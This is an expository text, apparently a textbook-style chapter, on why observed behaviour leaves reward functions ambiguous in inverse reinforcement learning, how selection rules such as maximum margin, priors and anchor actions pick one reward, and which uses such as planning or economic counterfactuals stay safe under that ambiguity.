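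A deadline can help separate the rewards that fit a given behaviour. Cao and colleagues consider an agent who stops at a known time and receives a known final reward, and whose other rewards stay the same at every step. At the last step, only the known final reward is still to come, so the agent's choices there determine the reward up to one unknown number per state. Earlier choices depend on the same numbers. If the agent can reach every state by a common time, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied futures, comparing early choices with late ones determines the reward up to a single constant. If the futures are not varied enough, more ambiguity remains.

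### Shaping, redistribution, scaling and masking

One can also describe a feasible set by giving one member and the changes that turn it into the others. Skalse and colleagues use this method to compare different kinds of data.

*Potential shaping* replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ must be zero wherever the process ends. The agent gains each potential on reaching a state and gives it back on leaving. Over a complete run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so the return falls by $\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. The Q-function and the value in each state both fall by $\Phi(s)$, and the advantages stay the same. Shaping therefore leaves the policy unchanged under all three behavioural models. For example, if the point halfway along path A has a potential of 3 and all other potentials are zero, the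 walker's first step is worth $-1 + 3 = 2$ and his second $-1 - 3 = -4$, before the 10 for the goal. The path is still worth 8.

Adding the same constant to every reward is a form of shaping if the process never ends, but if it does end, the constant can change the policy by favouring longer routes. If every step gave the walker 2 more reward, path A would be worth 12 and path B $13 - w$, so he would switch to path B for any $w$ below 1.

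*Redistribution over successor states* changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state while keeping its average the same. An agent that maximises average return is indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. Rewards for transitions that never happen can change freely. If rewards can depend only on the state and action, redistribution leaves them unchanged.

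The two commuters' rewards differ by these two changes. We can shape the reward of the woman who dislikes the direct train, using a potential of 4.52 at home, 2 at the interchange in time and 6 at the interchange too late. The direct train is then worth $-0.48 - 4.52 = -5$, and the onward trips are worth −2 and −6, as for the time-saver. The train to the interchange is worth $0.9 \times 2 - 4.52 = -2.72$ if she catches the connection and $0.9 \times 6 - 4.52 = 0.88$ if she misses it. Since she catches it four times in five, these average −2. Redistribution can replace both numbers with −2, which gives the time-saver's reward.

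*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It has no effect on an exactly optimal agent, but it changes how often a noisy agent chooses the best action. If all rewards double, a Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ changes trains on 72% of mornings instead of 62%. The scale is identifiable only if the observer knows $\beta$, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

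*Masking* lets the reward take any value on some set of transitions, usually ones the data cannot cover. A transition is *unreachable* if no run from a possible starting state can include it.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward function would leave each kind of data the same in a fixed environment. Their results assume unlimited data and a person who follows the assumed model exactly. A run is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of a run, which may begin at a later state.

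| What the observer has | Changes that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Runs sampled from either noisy policy | The same, plus masking of unreachable transitions |
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
| Runs sampled from that optimal policy | The same in visited states, and almost any change elsewhere |
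| Exact return of every run | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state, plus masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, plus masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible transitions only |
| Exact comparisons of gambles over runs | As for noisy comparisons of runs, plus positive scaling |

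The first row extends the result of Cao and colleagues to rewards that depend on the next state, and shows that behaviour under the two noisy models fails to rule out the same changes to the reward. Noisy agents take each available action some of the time, so their runs eventually cover every reachable state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for maximum-entropy agents with a time limit, and allow continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. The observer can identify the reward only up to shaping and changes in places that the agent visits with probability zero.

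An exactly optimal agent may never visit some reachable states, so its behaviour can fit many more reward functions. The walker never steps in the flowerbed. If the observer knew none of the rewards on path B, the flowers could have a reward of 100, provided that the walker's first step onto that path had a reward of $-100$ or less. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the rewards for transitions leading there may have to offset them so that leaving the usual route does not become worthwhile. The bound $w \geq -1$ depends on the observer already knowing that each step has a reward of $-1$ and the goal has a reward of 10.

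Comparisons, in which a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, can reveal more than behaviour does. A person can compare a single step with doing nothing, which shows whether that step has a positive or negative reward. Noise helps here too. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. With $\beta = 1$, a walker who preferred path A in 88% of comparisons would have returns that differ by 2, which gives $w = 1$. If the walker never made mistakes, they would always prefer path A, and this would reveal only that $w > -1$. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form and on having unlimited data.

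For noiseless comparisons of fragments of behaviour, they give only upper and lower bounds on the ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the comparisons. In some environments, the comparisons also stay the same under any change that keeps the rewards of individual transitions in the same order and leaves zero at zero. Such a change can turn rewards of 1 and 2 into 1 and 100, which may alter the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

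Combining two kinds of data can also narrow down the reward more than either does alone. Exact Q-values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while exact returns rule out redistribution but only some shaping.

### Differences in notation and differences in values

Some rewards in a feasible set differ only in how they express the same goals. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They study rewards that depend only on the state, in processes that never end. Two such rewards give the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and it doesn't matter which set is chosen. Other rewards fit the observed behaviour equally well but would lead to different choices in other environments. Amin and Singh call this *experimental*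 unidentifiability, and observing behaviour in more environments can reduce it.

In a fixed environment, two rewards count as differing only in notation if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Therefore, while the environment stays the same, any two rewards that fit the same fully known noisy policy differ only in notation.

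The commuters show why that qualification matters. Shaping alone would be harmless under any timetable. If the chance of catching the connection fell to one half, the shaped reward for the train to the interchange would average −0.92, and changing trains would still beat the direct train by 0.48. Redistribution replaced −2.72 and 0.88 with −2 in both cases, which matches their average only under the old timetable. Under the new one, the time-saver prefers the direct train and the other woman does not, so a difference that is only notational under one timetable can hide a real difference in what two people want.

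Optimal behaviour can leave real differences between rewards unresolved, even in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, except when there is only one state with two actions, some rewards share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. The walker's choice between two paths is, on its own, such an exception, since path A beats path B for every $w > -1$. But if he can also stay where he is, for a return of 0, he would prefer path B to staying when $w = 0$ and path B is worth 7, but not when $w = 9$ and it is worth −2. Shaping cannot turn one of these rewards into the other, because it changes the return of every complete route from the same start by the same amount, while changing $w$ affects only path B. A walker with $w = 0$ and one with $w = 9$ value the flowers differently, but watching more of the same walks would not reveal this, since both take path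 A every time.

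## How methods pick one reward

The walks on path A show only that $w \geq -1$, so a method that returns a single reward function needs a selection rule to choose a value for the flowers. The common rules all reproduce the observed walks, but they have different justifications and make different assumptions about the preferences that the walks leave open.

### Making the observed policy clearly best

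Ng and Russell wanted to avoid rewards, such as zero everywhere, that make the observed policy no better than any other. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they therefore suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rule is now usually called *maximum margin*. As The Gradient explains, the margin in a state is the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next best one. The rule adds up the margins and subtracts a penalty:

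$$\max_R \ \sum_s \Big( Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a) \Big) - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|.$$

The reward function must belong to the feasible set, and no single reward value may exceed a fixed size. Without this cap there would be no largest margin, since doubling every reward doubles the margin. The last term is an *L1 penalty*, a weight $\lambda$ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. It tends to make most rewards exactly zero, and Ng and Russell regarded such reward functions as simpler.

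Other versions measure the margin differently. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the return of the observed policy with that of the second-best policy, instead of comparing single actions state by state. For the walker this makes no difference, because he has only one choice to make. The margin of path A over path B is

$$8 - (7 - w) = 1 + w.$$

Suppose the analyst caps $w$ at 50. With no penalty, maximum margin returns $w = 50$, so the man would walk up to 50 extra steps to spare the flowers. With an L1 penalty on $w$, the rule maximises

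$$1 + w - \lambda |w|.$$

If $\lambda$ is above 1, raising $w$ above zero adds more to the penalty than to the margin, and lowering it below zero makes both terms worse. The rule then returns $w = 0$, which implies that the man does not care about flowers. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the rule returns 50 again. Two analysts who set $\lambda$ to 0.9 and 1.1 would infer $w = 50$ and $w = 0$ from the same walks.

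The shape of the penalty matters too. Replacing $\lambda|w|$ with $\lambda w^2$ gives $w = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is 5 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Maximum margin is biased towards rewards that imply strong motives. Suppose the commuter always changes trains, both onward lines have the same reward, and all rewards must lie between −6 and +6. Without a penalty, maximum margin gives −6 to the direct train and +6 to every other part of the trip. The direct train then falls short of changing trains by 17.4, compared with 0.48 under the time-saver's true reward.

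A recent rule measures the gap to a particular bad policy instead of the best alternative. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study data from several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the analyst declares an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The feasible set then contains the rewards that respect all the limits. A constant reward always passes, but it cannot distinguish the demonstrators from anyone else. Kim and colleagues therefore choose a reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy:

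$$\hat{R} \in \arg\max_R \ \big( J_R(\text{demonstrators}) - J_R(\text{baseline}) \big),$$

where $J_R$ is the average return under $R$. The baseline should be a policy that the analyst knows or assumes to be much worse, such as acting at random. For a language model, it can be the model before fine-tuning.

Whether this rule helps choose a value of $w$ for the flowers depends on the baseline. If the baseline walker tosses a coin to choose between the two paths, the gap is $(1+w)/2$, so the rule returns the cap of 50. If the baseline walker stays where he is, his return is 0 and the gap is 8 for every permitted $w$, so they all tie. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not single out one reward.

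One test of the rule used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The error was how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. The rule's average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

This measure is the reverse of regret, which evaluates the policy computed from the inferred reward under the true reward. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic tasks that required five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. They checked how often the model rated a correct solution above a nearly correct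 one, a test on which a constant reward would score 50%. Their method averaged 70% and the maximum-entropy method 32%.

### Fitting noisy behaviour

Maximum-entropy fitting, which Gleave and Toyer described in 2022 as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that makes the observed actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_R \ \sum_i \log \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the maximum-entropy policy for $R$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes the maximum-entropy method as choosing the most random behaviour that matches certain observed facts. This determines the policy but not which reward to return. All the rewards in that policy's fibre make the data equally probable, so choosing one requires another criterion.

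A method can select a reward with a *regulariser*, a penalty such as the L1 term. Without one, the result depends on the fitting procedure. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can solve the earlier equation $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ by repeatedly adjusting both numbers in the direction that most reduces the error. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it moves both numbers up equally and stops at $(1, 1)$. Starting from $(4, -4)$, it stops at $(5, -3)$. The starting point acts as a selection rule, even though the analyst never chose one. When the reward is a neural network, its architecture and training have a similar effect, but it is much harder to predict which reward will result. Skalse and Abate call any such tendency an *inductive bias*, and their formal definition is the same as that of a selection.

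If the data contain no mistakes, fitting without a regulariser behaves like maximum margin. Suppose the analyst knows the walker's step costs and the value of the goal, and sets $\alpha = 1$. The probability of path A is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1+w)}},$$

which rises with $w$. If the man took path A on all ten observed walks, the best fit is the largest $w$ the analyst allows.

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards that describes what the analyst believes before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir combine the prior with the observed actions to get a new distribution, called the posterior. *Maximum a posteriori* selection keeps only the reward at the posterior's peak. Suppose the prior for $w$ is a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, ten walks on path A give $w \approx 1.1$. With a standard deviation of 10,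 the same walks give $w \approx 4.4$.

More data would reduce this disagreement, because a noisy walker sometimes takes path B, and how often it does so eventually reveals $w$. But within a fibre, the prior alone determines the answer, no matter how much data there is. If the prior treats all rewards as independent normal variables with mean zero and equal spread, the rule picks the fibre's smallest-norm member.

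Levine, Koltun and Popović's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses a prior under which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. This is often sensible, but someone has to choose the features. If they describe only how firm the ground is, a flowerbed will get much the same reward as bare soil.

The peak of a distribution also depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. Suppose the analyst is sure that $w$ is positive and believes that $\log w$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the walker is exactly optimal, watching him take path A does not change this belief. The density of $\log w$ peaks at 0, which corresponds to $w = 1$, but the density of $w$ itself peaks at $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, even though both densities describe the same belief.

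### Fixing a reference point

Economists often get a unique reward by assuming that they already know part of it. The *anchor-action* normalisation fixes the reward of one action in each state, usually at zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). For maximum-entropy agents, it works because the policy leaves one free number per state, and the anchor supplies one equation per state. Setting the reward of the anchor action $a_s$ to zero in the formula for consistent rewards gives

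$$V(s) = -\alpha \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s].$$

These linear equations have a single solution for $V$, and the formula then gives the reward of every other action.

The assumption is most plausible when one action amounts to opting out, such as not buying anything. Rawat and Rust warn that it is otherwise "far from innocuous". If it is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and predictions for new situations may be wrong too. The commute has no obvious way to opt out. Suppose the analyst uses the direct train as the anchor at home and one of the onward lines as the anchor at the interchange. The other line also gets zero, because the commuter uses both equally often. The inferred reward then treats a missed connection as no worse than a caught one, although for the time-saver it is four units worse.

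*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* extends the method to restrictions on averages. The analyst chooses a probability $\nu(a \mid s)$ for each action and a number $g(s)$ for each state, and requires

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, R(s,a) = g(s).$$

Each such restriction leaves exactly one bounded reward that fits the policy. Putting all the probability on one action gives the anchor rule. Equal probabilities and $g = 0$ make the rewards in each state add up to zero. The commuter then gets +0.24 for changing trains and −0.24 for the direct train, as though she mildly enjoyed changing and mildly disliked the direct train. If the analyst has measured the actual rewards of some actions, their averages can serve as $g(s)$ instead of conventional values, and evidence then replaces part of the assumption.

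The log-policy reward, $R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ when $\alpha = 1$, requires no anchor. It is the consistent reward for which $V(s) = 0$ in every state, so choosing it assumes that no state is better than any other. For a walker with $w = 1$, who takes path A 88% of the time, it gives −0.13 for turning onto path A and −2.13 for turning onto path B. The difference of 2 between the paths is correct, but the reward is now for the turn itself. Everything after the turn, including the flowers and the goal, gets zero because the walker has no more choices to make.

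Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator". *Efficient Inference* uses the log-policy as a "pseudo-reward", a convenient stand-in for comparing policies in the environment where the behaviour took place, rather than as an account of what the agent wants. A similar identity underlies direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models.

### Choosing a reward to act on and choosing one to compare

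Some researchers pick a reward only as a step towards good behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. Their algorithm may never recover the true weights, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert. This is possible because two policies with the same expected discounted total of each feature have the same return under any weights. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead pick the average of the feasible set.

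Comparing two reward functions calls instead for a standard form, or *canonical form*, that is the same for equivalent rewards and different for others.

EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the canonical form

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The analyst chooses one distribution for the random states $S$ and $S'$ and another for the random action $A$. Adding potential shaping to $R$ does not change $C(R)$, because all the potentials cancel. EPIC then measures how closely two canonical forms correlate, which also removes differences of scale.

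*STARC* (2023) allows several canonical forms. One replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed policy, computed for the given environment. This removes redistribution as well as shaping. Under the policy of always changing trains on the original timetable, both commuters have an advantage of −0.48 for the direct train and zero for everything else, so the comparison correctly treats their rewards as equivalent on this timetable.

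When passengers catch the connection only half the time, the direct train's advantage becomes +0.6 for the time-saver and stays at −0.48 for the other woman. *STARC*, which rescales the canonical forms to the same size before comparing them, now places the two rewards as far apart as possible. The method works well here because it recomputes the canonical form for the new timetable.

Planning with the old canonical form would repeat the error of the adviser who mistook the time-saver for the second woman, because that form happens to be the second woman's reward.

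### Is the simplest reward a good guess?

Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards produce the same behaviour but some use requires different answers for them, no selection rule is safe for that use under every possible true reward. If all the rewards consistent with the behaviour lead to the same answer, it doesn't matter which one the rule picks.

Choosing a representative well can at most halve the worst-case error. If the two most distant rewards in a feasible set are a distance $\delta$ apart, any choice is at least $\delta/2$ from one of them. A choice at the edge of the set can be wrong by the full $\delta$, though one in the middle may reduce this to $\delta/2$. In most of the cases that Skalse and Abate analyse, $\delta$ is either zero or very large, so halving the error seldom matters.

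People usually defend penalties and priors by saying that they favour simple rewards. This is consistent with the proof, because a rule that fails for some possible rewards can still succeed for the ones people actually have. Skalse and Abate agree that the ambiguity may shrink if both the true reward and the inferred one must come from a restricted set. The defence therefore depends on whether real preferences are simple in the sense that the penalty or prior favours.

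Simplicity in this sense depends on how the analyst writes the reward down. Written as a table of six numbers, the time-saver's reward has an L1 norm of 23, and the reward of the woman who dislikes the direct train has an L1 norm of 0.48. An L1 penalty would therefore strongly favour the dislike, even though "she wants to save time" is also a simple explanation. Suppose the analyst instead describes rewards with two weights, one for travel time and one for boarding the direct train. If time is in minutes, the time-saver needs a weight of 0.1 and the other woman a weight of 0.48, so the penalty favours the time-saver. If time is in hours, the time-saver's weight becomes 6, and the penalty favours the other woman again.

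The flowerbed example has the same problem. The penalty was applied to $w$, the cost of the flowers on top of the ordinary cost of a step. An analyst could equally record the total cost of stepping on the flowerbed, $c = 1 + w$. The margin is then $c$, and an L1 penalty on $c$ with $\lambda$ above 1 returns $c = 0$. This gives $w = -1$, which means the man enjoys the flowers just enough to make up for the effort of the step, and the two paths tie.

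The Gradient compares Ng and Russell's penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples. Researchers can test a penalty there by checking the program's predictions on new examples. They cannot test the penalty on $w$ this way by observing more walks in the same garden, because $w = 0$ and $w = 50$ both predict path A every time. An artificial test with a known reward can help, but the result depends on which reward the researchers choose. In one of Ng and Russell's examples, only one state had any reward, which is the kind of reward that an L1 penalty favours.

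The choice matters most for penalties that no observation has tested. The L1 rule sets these to zero whenever it can. If a person has never had a reason to step on a flowerbed, the rule may infer that he doesn't mind doing so, and a robot acting for him would trample the flowers to save one step. Kim and colleagues suggest an additional constraint that makes actions no demonstrator took score lower than the best available action. This protects the flowers, but it also penalises harmless actions that nobody happened to try.

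Observing the man make a harder choice would give better evidence than either default. If path A were ten steps longer, its return would be −2, and he would still take it only if $-2 \geq 7 - w$, or $w \geq 9$. The L1 rule with $\lambda$ above 1 would then return 9 instead of 0. In both cases it returns the $w$ with the smallest absolute value that is consistent with his walks. The earlier 0 therefore reflects how short path A was, since he could have felt almost any way about the flowers and still taken it.

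## Uses for which every consistent reward gives the same answer

The selection rules disagree about the flowers, but some questions have the same answer whichever rule is right. A guide who only has to tell the man which way to walk in the same garden would recommend path A whether $w = 0$ or $w = 50$. Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test of whether the choice of reward matters.

### Testing a use

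Let $f(R)$ be what the data reveal about a reward $R$, such as the policy it produces, and let $g(R)$ be the answer that someone needs, such as the best route. Picking any reward that fits the data is harmless exactly when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2,$$

or in other words, when $g$ is constant on every fibre of $f$. The proof takes two lines:

- If the condition holds, the chosen reward has $f(\hat{R}) = f(R^*)$, so $g(\hat{R}) = g(R^*)$.
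- If it fails, two rewards fit the same data but require different answers, and anyone who picks one of them will be wrong if the other is true.

Square roots behave the same way. If $x^2 = 9$, either root gives $x^4 = 81$, but $x^3$ could be 27 or −27. The fourth power depends only on $x^2$, so we could compute it without taking a root. Similarly, when a use passes the test, the data already determine the answer, and the chosen reward is only a convenient step in the calculation.

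Every reward consistent with the walker's choice gives the same answer to "Which path is best here?" They disagree on "Which path would be best if path A were ten steps longer?", because the answer changes at $w = 9$. A use can also be safe for one person and unsafe for another, since its safety depends only on the fibre that contains the person's true reward. If the walker had chosen path B, $w$ would be at most −1, and B would remain the better path however long path A became.

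### Which data suffice for which uses

Skalse and colleagues write $f \leq g$ when the condition holds, and call $f$ "no more ambiguous" than $g$. The relation can compare two data sources as well as a data source and a use. In a fixed environment, for example,

$$R \;\leq\; Q^* \;\leq\; \text{noisy policy} \;\leq\; \text{all optimal policies} \;\leq\; \text{runs of an optimal policy}.$$

Each item contains enough information to compute everything to its right. If an item is too ambiguous for some use, so is anything computed from it.

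An observer can tell from a Boltzmann-rational commuter's behaviour how much worse the direct train is than changing trains, and so can work out her best route. An exactly optimal commuter's behaviour does not show this difference, so the observer cannot predict how often a more error-prone commuter with the same reward would take the direct train. Because the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies are equally ambiguous, an observer who sees a maximum-entropy commuter change trains on 75% of mornings can calculate that a Boltzmann-rational commuter with the same reward would do so on 62%. The observer does not need to know whether the commuter wants to save time or dislikes the direct train.

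Computing an optimal policy is one of the least demanding uses. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough for this, as long as the environment stays the same. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are an exception, because in some environments they give the same data for rewards of 1 and 2 as for rewards of 1 and 100. A 40% chance of the larger reward has an expected value of 0.8 with the first pair and 40 with the second, so taking the smaller reward for certain is better only with the first pair.

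Real planning algorithms often miss the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. If the walker's true $w$ is 9, a perfect planner that assumed $w = 0$ would still choose path A, but a planner that failed to find path A would choose path B, although staying put would be better.

### What a guarantee of safety requires

To conclude that a particular inferred reward is safe to use, one needs four premises:

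1. The behaviour comes from the true reward through the assumed behavioural model $f$.
2. The data determine $f(R^*)$ exactly.
3. The chosen reward has $f(\hat{R}) = f(R^*)$.
4. The use $g$ is constant on the fibres of $f$.

Therefore, $g(\hat{R}) = g(R^*)$. Premise 1 fails when people plan differently from the model, and premise 4 often fails in a new environment. Limited data and loose fitting can also undermine the argument, even if the model is right and the environment never changes.

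### Limited data

Suppose an observer watches the Boltzmann-rational commuter for 30 mornings and sees her change trains on 62% of them. A rough 95% range for her true rate is 44% to 80%, so the direct train's shortfall could be anywhere from −0.24 to 1.36. A negative shortfall would mean the direct train is the better route. After 1,000 mornings, the shortfall's range narrows to between 0.35 and 0.61.

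Whether that is precise enough depends on the use. The best route depends only on the sign of the shortfall, which 1,000 mornings of observation are enough to determine. But if the railway offered her a discount worth 0.5 on the direct train, the observer still could not tell which route would be better. The routes would then be nearly equal, so she would lose at most about 0.15 by taking the wrong one. In general, errors in choosing the best action are most likely when the options are close in value, which is also when those errors matter least.

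Rare actions are harder to handle because the inferred advantages depend on the logarithms of probabilities. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ takes some action one time in a thousand and otherwise takes the best one, the rare action has an advantage of about −6.9. There is a 37% chance that the agent never takes it in 1,000 observations, in which case the fitted advantage is minus infinity.

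*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* provides confidence intervals for some uses that pass the test. One is the difference in return between two policies. The log-policy reward gives this difference correctly because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. For the commuter who changes trains on 75% of mornings, the log-policy reward gives a return of −0.91 for changing and −1.39 for the direct train. The true returns are −4.52 and −5, but the difference is 0.48 in both cases. The confidence intervals require every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum, which rules out the problem with rare actions.

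An optimal walker reveals nothing about places he never enters, no matter how many walks we observe. This does not matter for a planner that starts where he starts and never leaves his route. But a robot that stumbled off the route would have to rely on whatever reward the selection rule assigned to the flowers.

### Rewards that fit too loosely

The all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, but a planner using it could do anything, even in the original garden. If the man's true $w$ is 50, path B has a return of −43 and a regret of 51. The result that optimal behaviour suffices for planning does not apply here, because it assumes that the chosen reward has the same optimal actions as the true one.

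Excluding the all-zero reward does not fully solve the problem. An L1 penalty on the total negative reward for stepping on the flowerbed led to $w = -1$, for which the two paths tie, so a planner might again choose path B. A planner that broke ties in favour of what the man did would produce a safe plan, but only because it was copying him.

For planning in the original environment, a chosen reward $\hat{R}$ is safe if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the true reward $R^*$, even if $R^*$ has other optimal policies too. If the demonstrator is optimal, any reward that makes the observed policy the *only* optimal one is therefore safe. This includes a reward that gives the commuter points for doing whatever she already does, so a reward can be safe for this use without describing her motives.

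Penalties, priors and restrictions on the form of the reward can also lead a method to return a reward that does not fit the observed behaviour. Comparing the policy this reward produces with the observed policy would reveal the error.

### Predictions that survive missing payoffs

Economists often infer rewards, which they call payoffs, to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. They call such a prediction a *counterfactual*. They have long known that behaviour determines payoffs only up to shaping, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). But Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that many counterfactuals are *identified* even though the payoffs are not, meaning that all payoffs consistent with the data give the same prediction.

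Their method is to pick a reference action $J$ and treat its payoffs as unknown. Once one fills in these numbers, the observed choices determine the payoffs of every other action $a$:

$$R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I - \gamma P_a)(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1}.$$

Here $R_a$ lists the payoffs of action $a$ in each state, $P_a$ contains its transition probabilities, and $b_a$ depends only on the observed behaviour, the transitions and the discount factor. The counterfactual is identified if the predicted behaviour is the same for every choice of $R_J$.

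Suppose a policy multiplies the payoffs of each action $a$ by a matrix $H_a$, adds some known amounts, and leaves the transitions alone. The condition then becomes

$$H_a A_a = A_a H_J \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If the policy only adds known amounts, every $H_a$ is the identity matrix and the condition always holds. If the policy halves the payoffs of one action and leaves those of the reference action unchanged, the condition would require $\tfrac{1}{2}A_a = A_a$, which is impossible.

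Removing an option is also safe if the states and the remaining transitions stay the same. Suppose one of the two onward lines from the interchange closes. A maximum-entropy commuter who used to change trains on 75% of mornings will now do so on 62%. This prediction is the same whether she wants to save time or dislikes the direct train.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the results with a firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, being active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling assets. Researchers seldom have data on these amounts, so they often set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both assumptions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, but they distort the estimates of the other payoffs. With a scrap value of zero, the firm has less to gain from entering, so the estimated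 entry cost has to fall to −0.5 to explain why it enters. With a fixed cost of zero, the estimated entry cost rises to 113.5 and the scrap value to 120. In both cases the estimated payoffs equal the true ones plus potential shaping. The potential for having been active in the previous period is 10 in the first case and −110 in the second.

The government then considers two subsidies for entry, either a fixed payment of 0.9 or 10% of the entry cost. Both reduce the real firm's entry cost from 9 to 8.1, so they are equivalent for that firm. The table shows what each model predicts for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

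| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry without a subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry with a subsidy of 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three models give the same answer for the fixed payment. They give different answers for the percentage subsidy because the subsidy's value depends on the size of the entry cost. When the estimated entry cost is negative, cutting it by 10% amounts to a tax.

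Changing the transition probabilities usually makes predictions depend on the unknown payoffs, but not always. If high, medium and low demand became equally likely in every period, the firm's chance of entering when demand is low would rise from 73.0% to 87.0% under all three sets of payoffs. This is because demand affects only the firm's variable profits, which the researchers can estimate separately from prices and quantities.

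### Costs hidden in other costs

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2012), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, had worked out what researchers really estimate when they set one of these amounts to zero. In their main model, behaviour reveals only two combinations of the three amounts:

$$\text{entry cost} - \text{scrap value}, \qquad \text{fixed cost} + \text{entry cost} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\text{next period's scrap value}].$$

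If a researcher sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated "entry cost" is the part of the entry cost that the firm could not recover by selling its assets, and the estimated "fixed cost" includes the cost of keeping those assets for another period. If the researcher instead sets the fixed cost to zero, the estimated scrap value includes the discounted sum of all future fixed costs. In the example above, this sum is $5.5 / (1 - 0.95) = 110$, which is why the scrap value rose from 10 to 120.

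Mislabelling these costs does not affect predictions about known additive changes, but it can reverse other predictions. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki consider shops that must own their land, in a region where the average land price falls from 10 to 9. At any current price, firms become less likely to enter, because they expect land to get cheaper and prefer to wait. Existing firms become more likely to leave, because they expect their land to lose value. A model with a scrap value of zero predicts the opposite. At a land price of 10, it predicts that the chance of entry will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%. Setting the scrap value to zero moves the resale value of land into the fixed cost, so cheaper land appears in the model as a fall in running costs.

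Low land prices also become more common, so the average chance of entry rises. The true average goes from 7.1% to 10.4%, but the model predicts 15.1%. More data on land prices would not correct the prediction, because the example assumes that the researcher already knows exactly how prices move in both cases.

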